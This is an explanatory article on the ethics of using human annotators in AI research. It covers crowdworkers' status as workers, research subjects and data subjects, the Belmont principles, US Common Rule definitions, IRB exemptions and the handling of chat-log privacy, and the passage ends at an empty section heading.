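# The ethics of using human annotators in AI research: ethics review, fair pay and the anonymisation of dialogue data

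## What annotators do and which rules protect them

Human annotators label, rate, rank, write or check data so that researchers can train an AI model or measure how well one performs. An annotator might mark every company name in a set of news stories, pick the better of two chatbot replies, or write a conversation from scratch for a model to learn from. The ethics of annotation concerns how researchers treat annotators and the people whose words annotators read. Laws and the policies of universities and conferences cover some of this, but much of it depends on the researcher's own judgment.

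### The work

*Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) examined 703 papers that used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through an online platform. The papers came from three leading conferences in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with human language) between 2015 and 2020. About 34% of the tasks were labelling, 43% evaluation and 23% production.

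In labelling, the annotator assigns a category to existing data. Some labels are factual, such as whether a word is a noun, while others, such as whether a tweet is sarcastic or hateful, depend at least partly on who is judging. In evaluation, the annotator judges a text, often one that a model generated, against a criterion such as fluency. In production, the annotator writes something, such as a caption, a translation, a set of questions or one side of a dialogue.

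Annotators whose answers draw on their own views also reveal some of those views. Sorting hate speech may reveal a person's political leaning, and writing stories may reveal much more. Shmueli and colleagues rate the risk of exposing sensitive information about the worker as low for factual labelling, medium for subjective labelling and evaluation, and high for production.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 NLP papers published from 2018 to 2025. In the later half of that period, evaluating model outputs made up about half of the recorded purposes, and building datasets a little over a third. Most of the rest, about a tenth, were human baselines, in which people attempt the same task as the model so that researchers can compare their scores. Baseline studies therefore measure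 the annotators' own performance, unlike tasks such as tagging nouns.

It is harder to decide whether workers who red-team a model, or test it with hostile prompts, count as human subjects. Kaushik, Lipton and London, in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, describe a 2020 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies so that researchers could train a safer one. The workers were both producing text and testing a model. The project's researchers also drew up a scheme for classifying the offensive language the workers used, and anyone who applied it to the data could infer which workers were good at being offensive, and in what way.

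### Who does it

Shmueli and colleagues found that Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, appeared in about 80% of the crowdsourced work in the 2015–2020 papers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues report that crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% of annotation tasks in 2018–2021 to 25.0% in 2022–2025, while the share done by specified groups, such as students, experts, hired assistants and colleagues, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. The share that researchers annotated for their own papers rose from 6.7% to 10.5%.

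Those figures are rough, and their decimal places do not mean much. On a small set of papers that people had also coded by hand, the language model matched the agreed human answer about who the annotators were in only 59.4% of tasks. Two people coding separately matched each other in 66.2%, because many papers describe their annotators vaguely. The shift in crowdsourcing is probably too large to be explained by errors of this size.

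Working arrangements for annotators vary between studies. *MedFabric* (2026), a study of how to detect fabricated statements in medical text, recruited three people with biomedical training by cold email and paid them by the hour. For *PRISM* (2026), which concerns recovering a language model's instructions from its internal activity, members of a related research lab did the labelling in their ordinary paid time. The annotators for *TherapyGym* (2026), a study of therapy chatbots, were two licensed therapists who are also co-authors.

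Less is known about the staff of vendors, companies that recruit and manage annotators and sell the finished labels to AI developers or research groups. The survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues has no separate category for them, and it covers only conference papers, so it misses work that companies commission and never publish. A researcher who uses a vendor may not know who did the work or on what terms, and the terms can be poor.

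### Three positions in one study

An annotator can be a worker, a research subject and a data subject at the same time. Each role has its own rules and a separate authority for complaints, and an annotator who loses one role still has the protections of the others.

Anyone who annotates for pay is a worker. Labour law, the contract and (for crowdworkers) the platform's terms govern what happens if annotators are not paid or lose their accounts. Crowdworkers usually count as independent contractors, so much of employment law does not cover them. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to ethical research on language models, describes crowdwork as insecure, with no guarantee of payment and without the complaint channels that ordinary employees have in many developed countries.

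Governments have begun to respond, but unevenly. The European Union's Platform Work Directive includes measures for deciding whether a platform worker is really an employee, and gives workers a right to human review when software makes a significant decision about them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Its definition of platform work includes tasks that people do entirely online, so it can cover annotation as well as food delivery. Only four member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 for writing it into national law (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, 2026). In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted a global treaty on platform work. Human Rights Watch welcomed the treaty as a major step (*ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026), but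 it binds only the countries that ratify it. For now, two people can rate the same chatbot conversation for the same researcher with quite different protection, depending on where they live.

Annotators are research subjects, roughly, when researchers interact with them, gather information about the annotators themselves and use it in their research. Research-ethics rules then apply, which typically means review by an ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB) and some form of informed consent. Scholars disagree about how much annotation meets this definition. Kaushik and colleagues regard a lot of routine labelling as assisting the research team, and they add that annotators who are not research subjects still face risks at work and need protection as workers.

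The third position, that of data subject, comes from data-protection law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A data subject is an identifiable living person to whom recorded information relates. Annotators easily become data subjects because platforms give researchers a persistent code for each worker. Shmueli and colleagues point out that a worker's 14-character Mechanical Turk code has also identified the worker's account elsewhere on Amazon, so a web search for the code could turn up the worker's product reviews and, through them, a name.

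*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) used crowdworkers to build language datasets, work that New York University's IRB confirmed was exempt from its oversight. The exemption settled the question of research ethics, but the researchers still held the workers' Mechanical Turk codes, which remained traceable. They had to keep the codes secure and out of the published data.

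*MedFabric* illustrates all three sets of concerns with its three annotators, who were paid by the hour. Before they started, each joined a call in which the researchers explained the task and its intended use in a publication. Each gave consent, much as a research subject would, although the researchers did not seek ethics review. The researchers also collected identifying details to confirm each annotator's biomedical background, then discarded those details.

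When annotators work on real conversations with a chatbot, the study also involves the people who had those conversations. These users have no contract with the researchers, receive no pay and may never learn that the study exists. They are not workers on the study, but they can be data subjects if the text allows someone to work out who they are. Under US rules they can also be research subjects without ever having met a researcher, if the researchers use private information that identifies them. *PRISM* avoided most of these issues by collecting no private user conversations and using prompts that came from public collections or were written by the researchers. Public collections don't remove the issues entirely, because some of them consist of messages that real people wrote.

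### The Belmont principles and the rules built on them

Most research-ethics rules that apply to annotation studies go back to the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the full text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission intended its three principles for cases that detailed codes do not foresee, so they are useful for AI annotation, which did not exist at the time.

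Respect for persons means that researchers should treat people as capable of making their own decisions and protect those whose capacity to do so is limited. In practice, this requires consent from people who have adequate information, understand it and are free from pressure. The commission warned particularly about pressure from people in authority. A doctoral student whose supervisor asks for 500 labels by Friday may find it hard to say no, even without being threatened.

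The commission defines beneficence as an obligation to do no harm, and to maximise likely benefits and minimise likely harms. Annotation can cause distress even when it looks harmless. Shmueli and colleagues recount that people who annotated broadcast news for the Linguistic Data Consortium, which builds language datasets, reported intense irritation, feeling overwhelmed and nightmares about the task. The consortium arranged activities to relieve their stress.

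Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission objected to choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate, rather than for reasons related to the problem under study. Suppose a team hires people in a low-income country to sort violent messages purely because their labour costs less, and the resulting filter protects customers somewhere else. Even if each worker agreed freely and came to no harm, there would still be the commission's question of whether the burdens and benefits were shared fairly.

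Congress created the commission through the National Research Act of 1974, in response to the scandal over the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972, researchers in that study observed the course of untreated syphilis in 399 poor Black men and withheld effective treatment after it became available. HHS expanded its own regulations on human subjects in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and in 1991 a number of federal departments adopted a shared version, which is why it is called the "Common Rule". A revision followed in 2018. HHS still describes the three principles as the basis of its regulations, and many other countries have modelled theirs on the American ones.

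As Kaushik and colleagues note, the Common Rule binds only institutions that accept US federal funds or agree to follow it. Nearly all American universities apply it to all their research regardless of who pays, but a company laboratory that takes no federal money need not. The rule also sets no minimum wage. For years, NLP papers rarely reported ethics review. Of the 703 crowdsourcing papers that Shmueli and colleagues examined, only 14 mentioned an ethics board. Conference organisers have partly filled these gaps with checklists for authors. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, introduced one in 2021, and the main NLP conferences followed in 2022 with one modelled on it. The NeurIPS wording, which appears in papers such as *BRACE* (2025), covers ethics approval and pay, with the minimum wage in the data collector's country as the floor.

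### The example study

An invented case, called the example study here, helps show how these rules apply together. A university team wants to know how well a chatbot serves its users. The team has 2,000 real conversations between users and the chatbot, and it hires 40 annotators through an online platform to rate them. Three annotators rate each conversation, which makes 6,000 ratings, or an average of 150 per annotator. The researchers would like to publish the ratings and, if they can do so safely, the conversations too.

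| | Worker? | Research subject? | Data subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 annotators | Yes, probably as independent contractors | Unclear until the team knows what it will learn about them | Yes, while the team holds platform codes or other traceable details |
| The users who wrote to the chatbot | No | Possibly, if the text identifies them | Yes, if the text identifies them |
| People whom the users mention | No | Possibly, for the same reason | Yes, if the text identifies them |

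The last row is easy to forget. A user who asks a chatbot how to deal with a drunken brother also gives the researchers information about the brother, who did not consent.

The team has to make most of the hard decisions before annotation starts. It must find out whether its 40 annotators are research subjects, and whether the answer changes if it also asks for their age and country to see whether different groups rate differently. It must know what to submit to the ethics board and whether it may begin before the board replies. It must also set a price for 6,000 ratings and decide whether that price covers the time annotators spend on instructions, on a qualifying test or on work the team later rejects. Some of the 2,000 conversations will probably touch on suicide or abuse, and everyone involved should know that before they start.

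The dialogues may also contain users' names, workplaces and illnesses. Annotators are strangers to these users, so the team needs to decide what to remove before annotation. The question is more pressing before release, because anyone could then read the data. A team that finds this work burdensome may consider having a model write the conversations or do the rating instead. That would remove some of the people from the study, but a model trained on real conversations may still repeat what users said in them.

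## Deciding whether annotators are research subjects

In the example study, the team must first decide whether its 40 annotators are research subjects. Under the US Common Rule, this depends on the definitions of "research" and "human subject", and the rule applies only to projects that meet both. HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) gives the official wording. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, shows that the same definitions were still in force in April 2026.

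### The two definitions

Research means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". This includes testing and evaluation, so measuring how well a chatbot performs can be research. Whether work counts depends on its purpose. Labelling 10,000 tweets for a linguist's paper on detecting sarcasm is part of research, but labelling the same tweets only to sort a shop's complaints is not. Shmueli and colleagues point out that the definition does not depend on publication, so a study can be research even if no journal accepts it. HHS also lists four activities that do not count as research: journalism and similar scholarship about specific individuals, public health surveillance, criminal investigations, and national security operations. An AI annotation study will rarely fit any of them.

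The definition has no exception for industry research, although Shmueli and colleagues say it typically leaves such research out. A company that publishes general findings seems to meet the definition. When a company need not follow the rule, the reason is usually that it takes no federal money.

A human subject is "a living individual about whom" an investigator, professional or student, obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person and then uses, studies or analyses it. A living individual is also a human subject if an investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about them, even without any contact.

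HHS defines most of these words. Interaction includes any communication between investigator and subject. Intervention includes physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and changes made to a person's surroundings for the research. Information is private if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it will not become public, as with a medical record. Information about behaviour is also private if the person can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording. Private information is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. HHS does not define "about", the word that causes most of the difficulty.

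A researcher can turn the definitions into questions and answer them in order:

1. Is the project a systematic investigation meant to produce knowledge that holds beyond the case at hand? If not, the Common Rule does not apply.
2. Which living people will the project gather information from or about? The list should include the annotators, the people who wrote the text and anyone they mention. Each group needs its own answers to the remaining questions.
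3. Will the team communicate with these people, or change something around them for the study, and obtain information by doing so?
4. If so, is any of that information about them, and will the team use, study or analyse it? If yes, they are human subjects.
5. Even without contact, will the team obtain, use or generate private information about them from which it could readily tell who they are? If yes, they are human subjects.
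6. Does anyone plan a later project, or a release of the data, that would allow questions about these people? The rule does not ask this, but a yes is a good reason to consult the ethics board now.

Answering yes to question 4 or 5 does not always lead to a full review, because the board may find the project exempt. Question 3 is usually easy to answer for annotators. Shmueli and colleagues argue that posting a task on a platform and receiving the answers is already interaction. Most of the disagreement is about question 4.

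### Information about annotators and information from them

Kaushik and colleagues argue that an annotator's status depends on whether the data that researchers collect and analyse are about the annotator or only come from the annotator. Data can be about people even when the researchers have no interest in them as individuals. In a trial of a blood pressure treatment, for example, researchers measure particular patients to draw a conclusion about everyone with the disease. Those patients are still human subjects, because the measurements are about them.

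In some annotation studies, the workers are both research subjects and a source of training data. Kaushik and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group of crowdworkers wrote five questions about a passage, at $0.15 a question. Another group had to write questions that a trained model would get wrong, and earned a further $0.15 for each success. The team compared the two sets of questions to learn how the set-up changed what people wrote, which made the workers human subjects. They were still subjects even though the team also used their questions to train question-answering models. Another team asked crowdworkers to write seven truths and seven plausible lies each, recorded their age and gender, analysed how lying varied with both, and then trained software to detect lies.

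Most crowdsourcing in machine learning instead aims to produce training data, for example by hiring people to mark parts of speech. The team communicates with the workers and uses what they supply, but Kaushik and colleagues think this does not satisfy the contact clause, because the knowledge the study produces is not about the workers.

Kaushik and colleagues note that crowdworkers have highlighted the passages that justify a label in some projects, while researchers have done so themselves in others. Because the task is the same, they argue, either both groups are human subjects or neither is. But researchers who label their own data do not seem to be experimenting on themselves. And if supplying information for a study made someone a subject, every member of every research team, in medicine as well as AI, would be one. They call that consequence absurd and conclude that these crowdworkers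 are extra workers for the research team.

The argument is strong when any competent person could do the task, but weaker when a team wants the judgments of particular kinds of people. A researcher in Boston can tag nouns in place of a crowdworker in Nairobi, but cannot supply that worker's own view of whether a joke about Kenyans is offensive. A team that needs that view is closer to studying the worker.

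Others had already treated most labelling as ordinary paid work. Shmueli and colleagues quote a 2017 paper by Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze, who reasoned that annotators are not human subjects because the research does not study their actions, though a study of how people annotate might be human-subjects research. This reasoning is close to the aboutness test. Teaching slides from Carnegie Mellon University in 2020 stated that "paid labeling does not require IRB approval" because it is not an experiment with human subjects. Payment makes no difference, because it plays no part in the definition of a human subject and universities routinely pay people who are plainly research subjects.

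Ethics boards interpret the word "about" differently. Kaushik and colleagues compared university guidance from early 2022. At Whittier College, interviews about things, products or policies, such as asking students about the cafeteria menu, may fall outside the rule. At Loyola University, a project counts as human subjects research if the team will publish or present the data and interacts with people through surveys, assessments or observation. The University of Washington, which Shmueli and colleagues quote, takes a middle position: questions about what people think or how they do something are usually about those people, but factual questions unrelated to them are not. A researcher who collects opinions of chatbot replies could get a different answer at each university. Some universities avoid the problem by requiring an application for all crowdsourced research.

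Shmueli and colleagues doubt that the line between research subjects and other workers is clear even in principle. The rule's drafters were thinking of medical research, and later behavioural science, and did not anticipate platforms that give researchers information they never asked for. Mechanical Turk reports how long each worker took over each task, even for tasks such as tagging nouns, and some NLP researchers have used those times. Researchers can also use its screening tools to select workers by age, financial situation or political affiliation. Shmueli and colleagues conclude that the status of crowdworkers is sometimes unclear, and that some may face real risks in work that does not require review. Kaushik and colleagues describe them as suggesting that all crowdworkers are human subjects, but this overstates their position. They warn that a ruling to that effect could have a "chilling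 effect" on university researchers and put them at a disadvantage to companies.

The two papers differ most over information that a team holds but does not analyse. Shmueli and colleagues regard a worker's platform code as identifiable private information, because the platform links it to a name, an email address and a bank account, so they think a researcher who receives the code needs at least an initial review. Kaushik and colleagues accept that payment details are about the worker, but they count only information that the team analyses to produce knowledge. The wording of the private-information clause supports Shmueli and colleagues here, since it applies to an investigator who "obtains" such information. However, a researcher usually cannot look up the name behind a code, so it is arguable whether identity "may readily be ascertained". Shmueli and colleagues suggest storing substitute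 codes that nobody can map back to the originals, which would remove most of the problem.

### Splitting a project in two

The contact clause applies to an investigator who both obtains information about people and uses, studies or analyses it. Kaushik and colleagues show that researchers can divide those steps between projects. They describe three teams that built language datasets from crowdworkers' writing, trained models on the datasets, and released them with an anonymised code for each worker. Because these teams analysed nothing about the workers, they may not have needed ethics review. Geva, Goldberg and Berant then used the released datasets in a 2019 study of the workers. They tested whether models trained on some workers' writing worked on other workers' writing, and they trained models to predict which worker had written a text. They never contacted a worker and held no names,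 so they may not have needed review either, although a single team that did all of this would have.

The division means that nobody checks how the collectors treated the workers. Anonymising the data helps protect workers from later exposure, but it cannot show that anyone told them what the task involved or respected their wishes. By contrast, when researchers reuse hospital samples, the doctor who took them was already bound by medical ethics, and when they reuse data from an ordinary medical study, a board has probably reviewed the original collection.

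Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the contact clause, so that it covers an investigator who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" the information. A team planning to publish data that others could use to ask questions about the workers would then need approval before collecting it, even if the team anonymised the data. Teams that later used the anonymised data would not need approval, as long as they did not try to re-identify anyone.

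A single team can also split its work between two protocols. It might collect ratings and ages under the first and analyse only the ratings, then anonymise everything and analyse the ages under the second. Extending the rule to cover releasing data would not help, because the team never releases any. For this case, Kaushik and colleagues recommend that boards judge the whole portfolio, meaning all the related studies that a team plans to do with the data. They acknowledge that this is difficult because AI researchers often think of their questions after they have the data. A board would have to tell researchers in advance which new questions need further review.

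HHS has not adopted the extra verb, which does not appear in the definition that the Congressional Research Service gave in April 2026. The department is considering revising the rule, but mainly to make it less burdensome. The examples in HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* include clearer terminology and wider exemptions for low-risk research. Clearer terminology could include an explanation of "about", which Kaushik and colleagues also asked for, but HHS does not mention the word. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, listed the revision as a planned proposal in July. In early December it was not among the pending rules in the federal government's *Executive Order Review Search Results*, so its timing is unclear.

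### Seven kinds of study

By Kaushik and colleagues' reasoning, annotators who mark product reviews as positive or negative to train a classifier are not human subjects, because the labels describe the reviews. A small change of wording can make them human subjects. For example, if the team asks how each review makes the annotator feel, and studies the answers, it is collecting information about the annotator.

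Under the aboutness test, people who rate the fluency of a model's text aren't research subjects either, because the finding is about the model. The answer can stay the same when researchers report how much their raters agreed, as they usually do, even though this may sound like information about the raters. In *TherapyGym*, agreement between the two therapists ranged from 0.23 to 0.72 across the 11 therapy skills they scored, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team used these figures to choose which skills were scored reliably enough to train a chatbot on, and kept nine. The therapists still aren't subjects under the test, because the team was checking the quality of its measurements. A board that follows the University of Washington's reading might disagree, because a rating is a report of what someone thinks.

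When a team analyses disagreement by annotators' age, gender or country, the annotators are human subjects, because those details are about them and the conclusion is about how groups of people judge. Removing names does not change this, since the contact clause does not require anyone to be identifiable.

People who take a test to provide a human baseline are human subjects too. A human score of 82% on a benchmark measures the people who took it, and readers will treat it as evidence of what people in general can do. The case for counting them as subjects is weaker if the team uses their answers only to find badly written questions.

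Preference data is harder to classify. An annotator picks the better of two chatbot replies, and the team trains a model to produce more replies like the chosen one. If the team uses the choices only to train the model, they are like any other labels, and the annotators are probably not human subjects. But papers on preference data often draw conclusions about what people prefer, such as that people like short answers or that preferences differ between countries. In that case, the annotators are being used as a sample of the public, and the team should treat them as subjects.

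Whether workers who do hostile testing are research subjects also depends on what the team analyses. In a 2020 project, crowdworkers provoked a chatbot into unsafe replies. Kaushik and colleagues think these workers may not have been human subjects, because the information they supplied was not about them in the relevant sense. But others could use the project's scheme for classifying offensive language to learn about the workers, which complicates this. A team can reasonably answer no to question 4 if it studies only which prompts made the model fail, but it has to answer yes if it studies which people were good at making it fail or how their tactics developed.

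Chat logs raise question 5, because the researchers have usually had no contact with the users. Someone who tells a chatbot about a divorce has given the information for a purpose and can reasonably expect that it will not become public, so it is private. If the logs include names, email addresses or account details, or if the story itself would readily identify the person, the users are human subjects. Users whom the researchers cannot readily identify fall outside the rule. Logs that users knowingly posted in public are less likely to count as private. If the researchers run the chatbot and alter its replies to see how users react, they are intervening by changing the users' surroundings for research, so the contact clause applies even to anonymous users.

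The conclusion about stripped logs is the least certain of these, because it depends on how easily researchers could identify someone. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators no longer think the definition of "identifiable" protects privacy well enough, because AI and other technologies make re-identification easier. The rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the definition at least every four years. The Service also suggests that policymakers may want to consider whether the protections are adequate when researchers use private identifiable information to develop AI, and whether the rule should cover such work.

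### Reasons that answer a different question

The definition of a human subject does not mention risk, so the fact that an annotation task was innocuous is not in itself a reason to decide against review. HHS defines "minimal risk" separately, by comparison with the harm and discomfort of daily life, and the level of risk affects what kind of review a project needs. A harmless survey of annotators' ages, analysed for a paper, is human-subjects research, while sorting violent posts to train a filter may not be, although it is much more likely to hurt someone.

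Employment does not settle whether annotators are research subjects either. The annotators for *PRISM* were the researchers' colleagues and labelled data in their ordinary paid time. If their labels described only the material in front of them, they were not human subjects, but that would be true whether or not they were salaried. If the researchers had reported how the annotators' accuracy fell during the day, they would have been subjects despite their salaries. Kaushik and colleagues argue more generally that a prior agreement can change what a person is entitled to without changing whether the activity is research on that person.

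*TherapyGym* used co-authors as annotators, and here the reason is at least related to the test. Co-authors are members of the research team, as most labellers are under the symmetry argument. But researchers can also be subjects in their own studies. A doctor who co-writes a paper and supplies its human baseline has still had their own performance measured. Kaushik and colleagues regard self-experimentation as a clear but rare case of human-subjects research.

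Shmueli and colleagues note that anonymity settles question 5 but leaves question 4 open. Consent cannot show whether someone is a subject either, because it is something researchers owe to subjects. The *MedFabric* researchers obtained consent from their three annotators without seeking ethics review. Obtaining consent was considerate, and people who only check medical statements are probably not subjects, but a sound justification for not seeking review would explain what the team learned about its annotators and what it did with that information.

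### The example study

The example study is research because the team wants to publish a general finding about how well a chatbot serves its users. The team interacts with all 40 annotators through the platform. By Kaushik and colleagues' reasoning, the annotators are still not human subjects if the team uses the 6,000 ratings only to score the chatbot. This holds even if the team compares the three ratings of each conversation to see whether the scale works. A stricter board may still want to look at the project because annotators are asked for opinions and the team receives platform codes.

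Asking for age and country to compare groups makes all 40 annotators human subjects. The team would not really avoid this by collecting the details now and analysing them next year under a separate protocol, which is the loophole Kaushik and colleagues describe. The team should also think before releasing the ratings with a code for each annotator, because with about 150 ratings under each code, a stranger could see that one annotator gave low scores to nearly every conversation about religion. The team should decide before recruiting whether it wants to ask questions about its annotators, and should tell the board if it might.

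Whether the chatbot's users are human subjects is a separate question. The team never contacts them, so the answer depends on the private-information clause, which applies person by person. If one in every hundred of the 2,000 conversations contains the user's full name, 20 people are identifiable. Those 20 human subjects are enough to bring the project under the rule, even if nobody could identify the other users and none of the annotators is a subject. The brother with the drinking problem may also be a subject, if the conversation shows who he is.

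Whether the chatbot's users are human subjects also depends on who removes the identifying details. If the team receives the raw conversations, it has obtained identifiable private information, even if it then deletes the names. If the company that runs the chatbot removes everything that would readily identify someone before handing the conversations over, the users are probably not human subjects. Otherwise the team should submit the project to its ethics board as research with human subjects, whatever it decides about the annotators.

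## Getting a determination, an exemption or approval

A team whose study may involve human subjects asks its institution's ethics board, or the board's support office, for a decision. There are four possible outcomes: a not-human-subjects determination, an exemption, approval after expedited review, or approval after full review. Papers often call all four "IRB approval", although only the last two are approvals. The confusion is common outside AI too. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the Common Rule, reviewed the emails it received between 2020 and 2024, and its *February/March Newsletter* (2026) lists "When is IRB approval required?" as a common question.

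### Four outcomes

The conditions below come from HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), supplemented by common university practice.

| Outcome | When it applies | Who decides | Consent under the Common Rule | Duties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not-human-subjects determination | The project is not research, or nobody in it is a human subject | Usually the ethics office | None | Ask again if the project changes |
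| Exempt research | All involvement of human subjects fits the exempt categories | Usually the ethics office, sometimes with a board member | Depends on the category | Follow the plan, protect the data, check before changing anything important |
| Expedited review | The risk is minimal and the research is on HHS's list | The board's chair or experienced members | Yes, unless the board waives it | Get changes approved first and report problems; usually no yearly renewal |
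| Full review | Other research with human subjects | A majority of the members present at a meeting | Yes, unless the board waives it | The same, usually with renewal at least once a year |

A not-human-subjects determination means only that the Common Rule does not apply. It does not show that anyone has checked the study for harm, and the team still has duties under labour and data-protection law. The rule does not require researchers to get the determination in writing, but a letter is still useful. WCG, a company that runs commercial ethics boards, notes that many publications want some form of board determination.

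Exempt studies still involve human subjects, and researchers still have duties to them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) *Guideline for Investigator Responsibilities When Conducting Exempt Research* (2026) tells the agency's own scientists to keep the final protocol and the exemption letter on file, train their staff, deal with complaints and record how they resolved them. Those who recruit through an outside service such as Mechanical Turk must also read the NIH guidance on such services.

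In an expedited review, a reviewer assesses the study in place of the full board, using the same criteria. The process is not necessarily faster. HHS's list of eligible research dates from 1998 and includes surveys, research on language and communication, and research on records collected for another purpose. An expedited reviewer can demand changes, but only the full board can reject a study. The full board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution.

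To approve a study, a board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, that subjects are chosen fairly, and that the plans for consent and privacy are adequate. It must also look for extra safeguards if the subjects are vulnerable to pressure, a group in which HHS includes economically disadvantaged people. Shmueli and colleagues observe that many Mechanical Turk workers live in developing countries such as India and Bangladesh, so an online study can include disadvantaged people without the researcher intending it. Boards are not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying the results, so a board reviewing a study of persuasive chatbots should consider the risks to participants but not the effects such chatbots might have on elections.

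### Exempt categories that fit annotation

Three of the eight exempt categories matter most here. The survey exemption, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(2), covers research whose only contact with people is through educational tests, surveys, interviews or the observation of public behaviour. The study must also meet one of three conditions:

- The team records the answers so that nobody could readily tell who gave them.
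- A leak would not reasonably expose the person to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- A board member carries out a limited review, described below.

If a team has 30 doctors sit an exam to compare their scores with a model's, the study is exempt if the team records the scores without names or codes that lead back to the doctors. If the team keeps the names, a low score could hurt a doctor's reputation, so the study needs a limited review. A survey of 16-year-olds about their use of chatbots would not qualify for the exemption, which for children covers only tests and observation of activities the researchers take no part in. This is a problem for crowdsourced studies because, as Shmueli and colleagues note, it is difficult to make sure that platform workers are adults.

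The exemption for benign behavioural interventions, 46.104(d)(3), lets researchers change something in an adult's experience and collect the person's spoken, written or recorded responses. The change must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, with no lasting bad effects, and the researcher must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. HHS gives the example of solving puzzles under various noise conditions. Participants must agree beforehand, and the study must meet one of the same three conditions on identity and disclosure.

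An annotation study would fit this exemption if half the annotators saw a model's suggested label before choosing their own, and the team measured how often they copied its mistakes. A study that showed annotators graphic threats to test whether warnings reduce distress would not fit, because the team would expect the threats to offend. Oregon State University advises that review under this exemption consider whether the research could offend or harm any prospective participant. Deception also disqualifies a study unless participants agree in advance that the researchers may mislead them or leave them unaware of the study's purpose.

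The exemption for secondary research, 46.104(d)(4), covers identifiable private information collected for another purpose. Researchers do not need consent if the information is publicly available, or if they record it without anything that readily identifies the subjects, do not contact them and do not try to re-identify them. Other provisions of the exemption cover certain health data and federal government data. A team that received customer-service chats from a company with the account names attached could qualify by copying only de-identified text into its research files. It would not qualify this way if it kept the account names to email the users later, or if it deleted the names but kept a home address that a user had typed into the chat. Unlike the survey exemption, this one applies in full to children's data, which matters because many chatbot users are teenagers.

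The conditions of the survey exemption concern what might happen if answers leaked and do not mention distress. Read literally, they might allow a team to show annotators hundreds of accounts of abuse and treat the collection of their ratings as a survey. But a careful reviewer would probably regard the accounts as an offensive intervention. Shmueli and colleagues argue that such material may take a study beyond minimal risk, which would also rule out expedited review.

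In a limited review, a board member checks whether the plans for privacy and confidentiality are adequate. A study under the survey or benign-intervention exemption needs this review only if the team keeps people's identities and a leak of their answers could hurt them. A study always needs it under the two exemptions for storing and reusing identifiable data with broad consent, in which people agree in advance to future research of a general kind.

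### Who may decide that a study is exempt

The Common Rule does not specify who decides whether a study is exempt. HHS recommends that institutions not let researchers decide on their own, because researchers have a conflict of interest. A wrong decision in their favour lets them start weeks sooner. They may also not know the regulations well. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* cites that recommendation as the reason a university office issues its exemptions.

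HHS allows an institution to write a checklist of yes-or-no questions that leads to a clear answer, and to let the researcher begin as soon as the completed form is on file. UC Irvine introduced a self-determination process for exempt studies in 2019. A checklist is reasonable for a short questionnaire about chatbots, but it is riskier for annotation, where the hard question is often whether a rating task counts as a survey. A yes-or-no form may not catch that. HHS has the final say on research it funds.

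### What to submit, when, and what to do about changes

An application usually includes the research question, the recruitment message, the instructions, sample items, the information or consent text, the pay and the source of the data. The team should also say which identifiers it will receive, where it will store them and whether it plans to release anything. For annotation, the sample items are the most informative part, because "participants will rate text" could describe restaurant reviews or suicide notes.

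The team should submit the study for review before it recruits anyone, including pilot participants if it might use their data. If a federal agency supports research that needs board approval, the research may not begin until the institution has certified the approval. If a university relies on another organisation's board, the two must document each one's responsibilities.

Once a board has approved a study, the team must report proposed changes and wait for approval, unless it has to act to protect a subject from an immediate hazard. An expedited reviewer can approve minor changes. Institutions have different rules for changes to exempt studies. NIH scientists must submit any change to the protocol, the recruitment or the study materials before they make it. The University of Georgia's *Streamlined IRB process updates* (2026) announced that researchers need only add a note to the file when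 the study team changes. The university expected this and other changes to its process to save 700 hours in a year.

Whatever the local policy, a team should go back to its ethics review office if a change to the study could alter the office's decision. Examples are new questions about the annotators, participants under 18, deception, more disturbing text, or a plan to keep or publish identifying details. Fixing a typing error in the instructions is not such a change.

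### Mistaken beliefs about boards

Shmueli and colleagues expect that most crowdsourced NLP tasks which need an application will turn out to be exempt. They also correct five beliefs that they think researchers may hold:

- Researchers can exempt themselves. Shmueli and colleagues say that only the board can grant an exemption, which is true at many universities but stricter than the federal rule.
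- Platform codes are anonymous. Shmueli and colleagues count them as identifiable, so they advise an initial review.
- Anonymous data never needs review. The team may still have interacted with people and learned something about them.
- Paid workers are not subjects. Payment does not change their status, though boards check that it does not become an undue inducement.
- Unpublished work needs no review. A team rarely knows at the start whether a journal will accept its paper.

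Coursework is an important exception to the last correction, because class assignments usually need no approval. This can cause problems if a student later wants to publish. Shmueli and colleagues found that the University of Michigan lets people apply for permission to use such data, while Winthrop University does not grant approval retroactively and warns that students may have to collect the data again. Students who might want to publish should therefore apply before collecting data.

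### Companies and other work outside the Common Rule

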